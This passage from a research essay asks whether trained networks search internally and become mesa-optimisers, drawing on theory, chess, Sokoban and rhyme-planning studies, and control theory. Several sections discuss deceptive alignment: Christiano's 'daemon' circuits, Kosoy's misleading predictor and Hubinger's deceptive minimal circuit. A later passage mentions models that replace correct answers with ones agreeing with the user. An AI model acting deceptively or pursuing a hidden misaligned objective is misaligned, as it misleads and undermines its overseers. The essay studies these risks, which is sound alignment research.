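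Even when a model searches by writing plans out, the number of possible plans still grows exponentially with their length. If a model needs 100 tokens to describe and assess a plan, 10,000 tokens are enough for 100 plans, which covers every two-step plan with 10 options at each step. Covering every six-step plan with the same number of options would take 100 million tokens. A model that searches in writing therefore needs good heuristics to choose which few plans to consider.

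Part of Millidge's argument therefore still holds, because a long search is hard to fit into a single pass. But a model can spread one over many passes. Vendrov's fixed budget is also less realistic for these models, since developers can let them write more when a problem is hard. If trying alternatives leads to more correct answers, training on those answers can reinforce the habit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list step-by-step written reasoning as a search method and discuss OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, under the heading "Training Search". But a written chain of reasoning may reach an answer without comparing alternatives, so its length is not evidence of search.

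Training can also replace search with a more direct strategy. A participant in a later discussion suggested that developers could have a model explore a large tree of possible lines of reasoning, then train it to produce the successful line without exploring the tree. This would be amortised optimisation applied to reasoning. The participant was unsure how well it would work, and thought the computation needed for search might instead keep growing exponentially.

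### What if training minimised computation?

Search uses computation, so a strong enough penalty on computation might seem to prevent it. Theorists have studied an extreme version, in which training finds the smallest possible circuit for a task. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates.

In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own aims that performs well only because doing so serves those aims. This is close to what researchers now call deceptive alignment. Christiano suspected that it could not, because if part of a circuit works out whether to predict well and always concludes "yes", a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and predict well anyway.

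This is hard to turn into a proof. The reasoning about aims could be so entangled with the useful work, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could separate them. A smaller circuit might exist even if no one could construct it. Christiano did not think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training methods also strongly favour simplicity. But he expected working on it to help with more important problems.

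Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample in which a circuit learns to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict well, the circuit has to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, so it contains an adversary. To answer the objection that this is only what the designers asked for, Kosoy supposed that the later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent imitates another agent that looks for a strategy whose best reply is as easy as possible to exploit. The designers use the circuit's predictions to find that reply and win the training games, but in the later games the predictions mislead them and they lose.

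In a simplified version of the trap, the opponent plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock throughout training. The designers learn to play paper, and the opponent then switches to scissors. The smallest circuit for this game would just output "rock" and would contain no agent, so Kosoy's example needs a game so complicated that working out what bait to play takes real computation, which the smallest circuit then has to reproduce.

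A second counterexample shows how making a circuit smaller can allow deception. Suppose a circuit has to predict what Christiano would answer after a given number of steps of thought. It could simulate the maximum number of steps and use a selector to pick his answer at the given step. A smaller circuit could omit the selector and always output his final answer. Its predictions would still be correct in training if Christiano decided never to change his answer after the given step on any question that might come up there. On other questions, he could use the extra steps however he liked.

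In both examples, the deception comes from the person or opponent whose behaviour the circuit predicts. A commenter therefore asked more narrowly whether looking for small circuits can itself produce deception, or whether the deception always has another source.

### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) tries to show that the danger can arise without an adversary in the task. The argument goes as follows:

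1. Take a set of tasks, each of which provides some training data and asks for a classification of a new image. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on these tasks works by searching for a good model and then running it.
2. Assume that on one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive model.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by choosing one of them at random. A policy's expected score on the large task is then its average score on the separate ones:

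   score on the large task = (1/number of tasks) × the sum of the scores on the separate tasks.

4. A circuit therefore scores at least B on the large task exactly when it averages at least B on the separate tasks. The smallest circuit that does so is the same in both cases.
5. That circuit sometimes faces the task on which it finds a deceptive model. So there is a single task for which the smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

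The underlying problem is that the fastest way to search for a model may not find the fastest model. A penalty on the outer circuit's size does not apply to the model that circuit finds.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first two assumptions. A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would apply equally well to any other property. The proof also never uses the fact that the circuit searches. It shows only that a statement about a set of tasks is equivalent to a statement about one combined task.

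Another commenter questioned the first assumption, arguing that if a computation always gives the same result, the fastest program should just store the result, so it should replace search with stored policies. Hubinger replied that this becomes less efficient as the number of tasks grows. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and said he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent on an unlimited set of such functions. The commenter accepted that a table would fail there but still expected the best circuit to consist of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. Vendrov similarly does not think search is the most efficient method for modern tasks and networks, and he adds that gradient descent doesn't select for minimal circuits anyway.

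### Storing answers or computing them

Demski at first took Kosoy's example as a case of control without search, because he thought a minimal circuit would never search and would do something closer to memorising a search's results in compressed form. Kosoy answered that a circuit can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine with a number of gates roughly proportional to t². Running the search inside the circuit may therefore take far fewer gates than storing its results.

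The comparison depends on the size of the input. An input of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a complete table has 2^n entries. Suppose a search takes n³ steps, which by Kosoy's estimate requires about (n³)², or n^6, gates. Leaving out constant factors gives these sizes:

| Input | Entries in the table | Gates to run the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 64 million |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 4.1 billion |
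| 60 bits | 1.2 billion billion | 47 billion |

The table is smaller at 20 bits, but the search is far smaller at 40. If the search took 2^n steps, a circuit that ran it would never be smaller than one that stored the answers. Demski concluded that the smallest circuit stores answers only when the search takes exponential time or worse. By Kosoy's estimate, the two circuits are the same size when the search takes 2^(n/2) steps. Her estimate is cautious, since known constructions need only about t × log t gates for a search of t steps, which would make the search smaller even at 20 bits.

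Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10^30 possible values, so a complete table would be too large for most real inputs. The smallest circuit could combine a table with search. For board games, one commenter imagined storing tables for the most common endings and calculating everything else. The circuit could also use a compact rule, like the one for the open grid, which is smaller than either a table or a search. Minimising computation rules out wasteful search, but it does not by itself determine whether training favours efficient search or control.

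### Controllers can be simple too

Demski pointed out that search isn't the only short way to pursue an objective in many situations, because a controller that combines a world model with a formula, like his guided missile, can also be simple. This makes the compression argument much weaker.

The pursuer that intercepted a moving target is a small example. When the target is at distance D and moves at right angles to the line between them, with speed v, a pursuer with speed s reaches it after

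t = D/√(s² − v²).

A search might instead test each of 360 directions at 20 possible times, making 7,200 predictions. The formula is about as short as a program that tests them all, and it runs thousands of times faster. It also works for any distance and any target slower than the pursuer, so it generalises without storing separate responses.

A preference for short programs therefore gives search no clear advantage on a task like this, and a limit on computation favours the formula. Demski concluded that if researchers prevented mesa-searchers by restricting the processing power available for internal search, controllers of this kind might still appear, because they use very little.

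## How capable are trained networks without search, and do they search inside?

Theory does not settle whether training produces search, so researchers have examined trained networks directly. Most of the evidence comes from games. A program outside the network may search by calling the network many times and comparing the results, and the network may also search internally while computing a single output. Switching off the outside program shows how capable the network is alone, but not whether it searches internally.

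### Chess without tree search

AlphaZero, the successor to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, combines a neural network with a tree search, as does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same approach. The network has a policy output, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates who will win. The search uses the probabilities to choose which lines of play to explore and the value output to score the positions it reaches. The program then plays the move that the search explored most.

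The program can also use either output without the tree search. It can play the move with the highest probability, or it can score the position after each legal move and play the move with the best score. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between these versions, a network of their own, and Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches. They also tested the players on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

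| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 tree-search simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 tree-search simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |
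| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

These are Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91 per cent. AlphaZero with tree search is rated 693 points above its policy output alone, which corresponds to an expected score of about 98 per cent, so tree search helps a lot. But Leela's value output, without tree search, is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with tree search. A better network can make up for most of the missing search, so we can't tell from a program's strength alone whether it searches. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the players also differ in their inputs and training.

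A player that uses only the value output still compares candidates, because it scores about 30 positions, one for each legal move. By Vendrov's definition this is a search, though only one move deep. The policy output is a cleaner test, since it gives every legal move a probability in a single pass.

### A network trained on a search engine's answers

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. They took the positions from 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, work that would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The network learned to predict these scores. In play, a short program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with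 the highest score.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It cannot have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

This is amortised optimisation on a large scale. Stockfish did the searching beforehand, and training compressed its results into a network that can score a move in one pass. The experiment shows that a network can store much of what a search finds, but not that training could reach the same skill without a search to learn from. The same caution applies to AlphaZero and Leela, whose policy outputs learned to match the results of tree search. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, is better evidence on whether training needs a search to learn from, because its developers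 did not train it to match search results.

The network also has several weaknesses:

- It sees only the current position, so it cannot tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for this, but the network still cannot plan to avoid being forced into a repetition.
- It may fail to finish a game that it is winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same score of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five, so the network can switch back and forth between winning plans without completing either.
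- It makes occasional tactical mistakes. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, perhaps partly because programs punish such mistakes more severely than people do.

The second weakness is a failure of steering, because when the chess network is far ahead, its scores for different moves are nearly all the same and no longer indicate which move brings checkmate closer. By contrast, a thermostat's correction gets smaller as the room approaches the target temperature but still points toward it. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this weakness in the network by calling Stockfish, an engine that searches, when the five best moves all scored above 99 per cent, so the published rating depends slightly on search.

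Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly instead of scoring each move separately. These solved 65.7 per cent of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for networks that scored moves. But each position provides only one best move and about 30 scores, so the scoring networks had far more training data. They think this explains much of the difference, so the result is weak evidence that comparing moves helps.

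*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a Leela network with 240 million parameters that handles some positions usually thought to need long planning. In one, it finds the only move that leads to a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. In another, it finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played. These selected examples show what such a network can do, but not how often it does it.

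### A game that needs search

In a discussion of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, one participant argued that a large enough collection of heuristics could perform arbitrarily well on any realistic task. Another responded with a game designed to defeat heuristics. On each turn, a player adds A or B to a string, and the computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled value that nobody knows how to predict without calculating it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1.

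In a one-player version with a random starting string, a player who chooses letters by any rule of thumb should win about half the time. A player who can calculate hashes in advance can search instead, testing complete ten-letter sequences until one wins, which takes two attempts on average. With 1,024 sequences to test, this player will almost certainly find a winning one.

The first participant replied that the claim covered only "realistic" tasks, a term they could not yet define. Most practical tasks probably resemble chess, where positions have regularities that a network can learn. But some, such as breaking a code, resemble the hash game, which uses functions designed to have none.

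### Leela's future moves

A network that plays well without tree search might still search internally. Researchers have looked for this mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict information, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change part of that activity and measure the effect on the output, which shows whether the network uses the information. Even a network that uses information about the future may be following a single line of play, so evidence of search must also show that it compares alternatives.

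In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters and 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to find where information about a move is stored. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the checkmate is the third move.

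For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the position in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the internal values for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If Leela's choice depended only on how the current board looks, the square h4 would not matter much, since no piece moves there for another two moves.

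But the third move's destination square was unusually important. Replacing its values in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing the values of even the most influential square would lower 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

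Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other components follow how particular pieces move. When they stopped these components from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the odds fell at least as much in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

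These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it searches, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions.

### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested more directly whether Leela compares lines of play. He selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. He then disrupted the squares involved in one line and measured the effect on the other.

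Disrupting the first move of one line made Leela more likely to choose the other, but this is weak evidence that it compares the two lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering one tends to raise the other. Disrupting a line's third move often had the same effect. This result is more informative because it shows that the choice between two first moves depends partly on what would follow each.

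A mesa-searcher would produce this result by predicting the outcome of each line, scoring both and choosing the better one. But a network could also produce it without scoring complete lines, if it had learned patterns that make a first move more probable when a strong third move is available and applied them to each line separately. Cruz found that the component carrying information back from the third move seems to work independently on the two lines. He concludes that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

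He also found effects for the fifth and seventh moves, although his probe was much less accurate for the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. The network appeared to use the same mechanism at different distances, which suggests a reusable procedure. But it used different components for different types of position, such as those that led to checkmate and those that did not, which is how a collection of specialised rules might work.

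### When look-ahead is overruled

In some puzzles, one of Leela's earlier layers favours the correct move but its final output does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found this pattern in 8,648 puzzles, while the network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same criteria.

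Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. It represented the future moves of the correct line, and those representations affected its output. But 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved sacrificing material, and the network usually rated a quieter move higher. Its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered its internal activity to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

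Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's tree search, which generates its training targets, on the same puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so a faulty training objective does not explain these failures. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference that usually works. The last layer also makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped after different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670.

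This makes it hard to call Leela's network a mesa-searcher, even if it does compare lines of play. It chooses moves using a mixture of look-ahead and learned preferences, and the preferences sometimes override the look-ahead. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. But those values come from running the network again on each new position, so they were not available in the pass that chose the move.

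### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make a level impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with only 1.29 million parameters that learned the game from rewards. The network had no built-in planner or model of the rules. It runs three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves.

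Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which compares several plans. A probe could predict which way the network would push the boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The network used the information the probe read, since editing it to send a box in a different direction often changed the box's path. At least one alternative direction worked in 82.5 per cent of cases.

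Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra thinking steps by showing it the same starting picture several times without carrying out its moves. During these steps, the plan the probe read became longer and more accurate. Six steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent, but more than 16 gave slightly worse results. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

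The network had also learned to gain thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its plan improved about 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. This is good evidence that the network needs time to build a plan, but it could need that time even if it never compares one plan with another.

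Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compared plans and found none. Using a probe, they could not find a separate value for each plan. The levels that benefited most from thinking time were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. Thomas Bush and colleagues, who studied the same type of network at about the same time, also found plans that affected its actions. Bush and colleagues suggested that it searches in two directions, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe the evidence for this as qualitative.

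### How the plans compete

A year later, a different team led by Taufeeque worked out much of how the network builds its plans (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They report that certain parts of its memory work like maps of the level, each for one direction of movement. A high value at a square on the "right" map means a box there will move right. Erasing the previous contents of the 59 maps that hold the plan lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other parts of the memory lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

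The network builds a path by marking a few squares next to the boxes and targets, then extending these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. If two routes from a box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

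This competition can turn a small difference between routes into a choice. Suppose two routes start with strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, and at each step, each route's new strength is 1.5 times its old strength minus half the other's. The strengths become 1.05 and 0.85, then 1.15 and 0.75, then 1.35 and 0.55, then 1.75 and 0.15. The difference doubles at each step, and the weaker route soon disappears. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that produce this competition in their network, both routes remained active.

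This is the clearest evidence from any of these studies that a network compares candidates. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and they found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. The network does generate alternative routes and select one, but the strength of a route is an odd kind of score because it does not measure the route's length, even though the training reward penalises every step. The network usually prefers short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, which gives them an advantage in the competition. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

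The network therefore meets Vendrov's definition of search, at least on a small scale. It is less clear whether it meets the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network represents the target squares, but the preference for short routes comes from how it builds routes. Someone looking for a complete mesa-objective among the stored values would miss that preference.

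### Rhymes in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. The model produces one token at a time, and nothing in its design requires it to represent a later word in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the study's explanations apply only to the prompts it examined.

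*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It divides this planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents something about a later word, such as the rhyme that the second line of a couplet needs. In backward planning, the model uses this representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. For example, a line that will end in "rabbit" needs earlier words that "rabbit" could plausibly follow.

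Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that language models can represent a coming rhyme but make little use of that representation. They tested models of more than ten sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. A probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But interventions at the line break had almost no effect on any model except Gemma-3-27B. The others continued to rely on the word at the end of the first line.

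In Gemma-3-27B, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the rhyme word at the end of a line to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced about 90 per cent of this effect to five components. They seem to find planning in far fewer models than *What's the plan?* does. This may be partly because they separated the line break from the rhyme word just before it, while a broader test of the end of the line could count both.

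None of these findings shows that a model drafts several lines internally and compares them. A stored rhyme that influences the words before it is more like a thermostat's target temperature. The model can steer toward it by adjusting each word to what it has already written. The evidence is therefore compatible with a mesa-controller that does not search, although it does not rule out a search for the rhyme word itself.

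### Collections of narrow rules

Other research has found that a network can perform a task that looks algorithmic without using a general algorithm. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. An earlier study by Nanda and colleagues instead found a single learned algorithm for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

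Narrow rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a network adds 36 and 47 using two rules. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers and makes answers from 78 to 87 more likely. The other uses their last digits, 6 and 7, and makes answers ending in 3 more likely. Neither rule can add, but 83 is the only answer that fits both. A network with enough of these rules could get most sums of familiar sizes right but fail on longer numbers.

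Arithmetic does not involve steering, so this is only indirect evidence about mesa-controllers. But it shows that success at a task is poor evidence that a network uses any particular method, even when people would use a simple general procedure. Leela has look-ahead, but its layers suggest that it also has preferences resembling ordinary rules of thumb. In one example from Sandmann and colleagues, the early layers favoured captures, the ninth favoured checks, and the correct sacrifice ranked first only in the final output.

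These results also suggest that whether a network searches may not have a single answer. The Leela network uses look-ahead in some positions and relies on general preferences in others. Even the Sokoban network, which builds and compares routes, has fixed biases that decide between closely matched routes.

### Search in written reasoning

A language model can search in text by writing down alternatives and assessing them, even if no single pass through the network compares them. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. Sandmann and colleagues describe such a model as a policy that guides a search over possible chains. Training then rewards the chains whose answers pass a program's check. Leela's training is similar. Tree search finds good moves, and the network is trained to be more likely to suggest them immediately.

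Today's AI agents usually add another layer of search. A coding agent may propose a change to a program, run the program's tests, read the errors and propose another change. An outside program may also run several copies of the agent and keep the best result. These agents make some choices by comparing alternatives and others in a single pass.

The parts of a mixed system that don't search can still determine the outcome. Suppose a purchasing assistant compares suppliers carefully but always lists the same three. It will find the best of those three, but the network has already excluded every other supplier without comparing them. If the habit of listing those three came from training and serves the wrong objective, the assistant contains something like a search-free mesa-controller inside a search.

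More search can correct a bad habit of this kind only if the better option sometimes comes up. If a model proposes the best plan 1 time in 20, ten independent attempts will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and fifty about 8 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues saw a similar effect in Leela. With enough tree search, the full engine solved the puzzles that its network had got wrong, but it needed less search when they took the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

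A written comparison may also have little influence on the answer that follows it. Sandmann and colleagues mention studies of language models in which the right answer could be read from the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with one that followed false examples in the prompt or agreed with the user. A model's final action could similarly depart from its written reasoning. To test this, researchers would have to change the written comparison and see whether the action changes.

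### What remains unmeasured in frontier models

The most detailed evidence comes from the smallest networks. Researchers can describe much of the Sokoban network's planning process, but Gemma-3-27B has about 20,000 times as many parameters. They have traced how Gemma carries a rhyme from one line to the next, which is a very small part of what it does. None of these experiments examined the internals of a frontier model from 2026.

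For those models, the most basic unknown is whether a single pass compares possible actions when an agent chooses its next step in a long task. If it does, researchers would also need to know how many actions it compares, how far ahead it looks and what it uses to score them. If a probe found that a model represents the likely result of one action in detail but not the results of any others, that would be evidence of a world model but not of search.

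These studies also don't measure how much an agent's ability depends on search in each place it can happen. The chess tournament could separate the network from the tree search because the developers had built them as separate parts. A comparable experiment on an agent would test it with no written reasoning, with reasoning but only one attempt, and with the full system. The results would be harder to interpret than those from chess, because an agent without written reasoning loses its working memory as well as its ability to compare plans.

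Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal. An agent's success does not settle the question, since the chess results show that a network can perform very well after another system has done the searching.

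## Does a search-free controller keep its objective in unfamiliar situations?

Vladimir Mikulik defined mesa-optimisers by search because he thought that, given a very strange input, a searching system would still pick an output that scores well on its mesa-objective, while a controller would be more likely to stop working. He had fairly low confidence in this argument.

Demski agreed, also with low confidence, that a controller without internal search seemed more likely to become incoherent off-distribution (outside the range of situations met in training). But he thought a controller might well remain coherent while aiming at an unintended objective, and that this might be a significantly different alignment problem from the one mesa-searchers pose.

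### Where a formula runs out

The pursuer that calculates its course shows how Mikulik could be right. Its formula for the time to reach a target at distance D, D/√(s² − v²), works only if the pursuer's speed s is greater than the target's speed v. Suppose every target in training was slower than the pursuer, but a new one, 400 metres away, moves at 60 metres a second while the pursuer can reach only 50. Then s² − v² is negative and has no real square root, so the formula gives the pursuer no course to follow. A search that scores many courses by how near they bring the pursuer to the target would still find the closest one, which passes within 221 metres.

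The search can still choose a course only because it uses graded scores. If it scored a catch as 1 and a miss as 0, every course would score 0 and it would have no basis for choosing. A simpler controller that always turns toward the target's current position would also keep chasing, because it has no equation to solve. So whether a controller breaks down depends on how it works as well as whether it searches.

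Nor does search help when the world model is wrong. The control rule u = −0.618x, which matches a perfect mesa-searcher, assumes that each correction has its expected effect. If a correction has b times that effect, then

x(next) = x + bu = (1 − 0.618b)x.

The rule still brings x to zero for any b between 0 and about 3.2. When b is 2, x goes from 10 to −2.4 and then to 0.6. But if the wiring is reversed, so that b is −1, x goes from 10 to 16.2, then 26.2, then 42.4. A mesa-searcher that still used the old model would choose the same corrections and also fail. To recover, it would have to revise its model, which it can't do just by comparing plans. Mikulik's argument is strongest when the model remains accurate but a stored response or formula no longer applies.

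### Habits that push in different directions

Demski makes a related argument in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. One harmful habit in a policy gives little reason to expect others, and even less reason to expect them to serve the same wrong goal, unless the policy has compressed its strategies into a represented objective. If that objective is wrong, the strategies will all steer toward the same wrong goal.

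Suppose a policy has 100 habits, each of which pushes some quantity up or down by 1 in a new situation. If the directions are independent and random, the pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about √100, or 10. If a single stored target makes them all push the same way, the total is 100. Demski concluded that one might not expect a policy to pursue a misaligned goal with high capability unless it explicitly represents that goal.

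A commenter on his post argued that values don't have to be explicit. A system might learn strategies that work in training and then adopt new ones that fit with them. The early strategies could build in values that the system never abandons, even though it doesn't store them anywhere. The commenter also suggested that one central value could be a "cloud of interlocking heuristics" with essentially the same effect. People do something like this when they want to act on a value without appearing to hold it. The commenter granted that such a value might be harder to extend to new situations.

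The calculation above supports the commenter if the habits are not independent, and they may well not be. The same reward shaped all of them in the same situations, so many could depend on the same proxy. If 20 of the 100 habits respond to one proxy and the rest are random, those 20 produce a steady push of 20, while the other 80 typically add up to a push of about 9 in a random direction. In Barnett's lunar lander, all three rules respond to red ground, so they consistently steer the lander toward it without storing it as an objective.

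A search-free controller can also represent its objective explicitly and combine it with knowledge of the world by calculation, as the pursuer does with the target's position and its own speed. A pursuer with the wrong target would consistently pursue it from any position its formula covers. The distinction in Demski's argument is therefore between policies that represent an objective and policies that don't, and search-free controllers can be either.

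### What zero error requires

Several mathematical results address what a controller must contain to work in many situations. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied linear systems, in which effects add together and are proportional to their causes. They proved that a controller needs two things to remain stable and keep regulating its output after small changes in the system's parameters. It needs feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback loop must include a model of the process that generates the outside signals the controller has to follow or resist.

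In the heated room, the accumulated-error term can keep the temperature on target in steady weather because its running total stays constant while the error is zero. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes this kind of control as containing an internal model of constant signals. Here that model consists of only one stored number and a rule that the number doesn't change by itself.

Now suppose the air outside gets colder by 0.5 degrees every hour. To hold the temperature steady, the heating rate has to rise by 0.05 degrees per hour every hour. The running total provides 0.05 for each degree-hour of past error, so it grows fast enough only if the room stays 1 degree too cold, at 19 instead of 20. A second running total that adds up the first could remove this error, because it could reproduce a steady trend. To cancel the effect of a regular daily cycle, the controller would need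 a component that oscillates once a day.

If the error is zero, a controller driven by error receives no signal that the weather has changed. If the heating still has to change, the cause must be inside the controller. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, generalised this reasoning to systems that need not be linear. His basic theorem assumes the following:

- The system has finitely many states and always ends up following the outside world, wherever it starts.
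- The error is then exactly zero.
- Outside events affect the controller only when there is an error.
- The controller's sequence of states contains enough information to identify the state of the outside world.

Under these assumptions, the controller's states change in step with the outside world's, and each outside state has its own controller state. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post that explains the theorem, calls the assumptions pretty strong. Wonham thought that the principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence and leaves learning and real problem-solving unexplained.

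A controller can keep steering toward nearly the same outcome without a perfect model. In the example of the room with falling temperatures, the controller has the wrong model for the new weather but still holds the room within a degree of its target. This example is at least as informative about search-free mesa-controllers as the theorem is.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a broader claim, which they thought would apply to the brain. In their setting, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are:

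H = −(the sum over outcomes z of p(z) × log₂ p(z)).

If a room is at 18 degrees half the time and 20 degrees the other half, the entropy H of its temperature is 1 bit. If it is at 20 degrees nine times out of ten and 18 degrees otherwise, H is 0.47 bits, and if it is always at 20, H is zero. H is also zero if the room is always at 35, so by this measure a controller succeeds if it keeps the temperature consistent, even at a level nobody wants.

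The proof has two steps. Suppose that in the same state of the system, a regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy by shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore bring about only one outcome in each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its actions are then a function of the system's state:

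action = h(state).

Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system if its actions are a function of the system's state. They admit that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. The theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's title, which refers to every good regulator.

Wentworth made a more basic criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and a regulator that just outputs a copy of this state would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator could also count as a model if it took the same action in every state. By that standard, a heater that always runs at the same power would be a model of the weather. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*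 (2025) doubts that the theorem is useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends this criticism to the internal model principle. He argues that both results define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. In his view, a real model has to make predictions that represent features of the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. It is doubtful that the running total in the heated room meets this standard.

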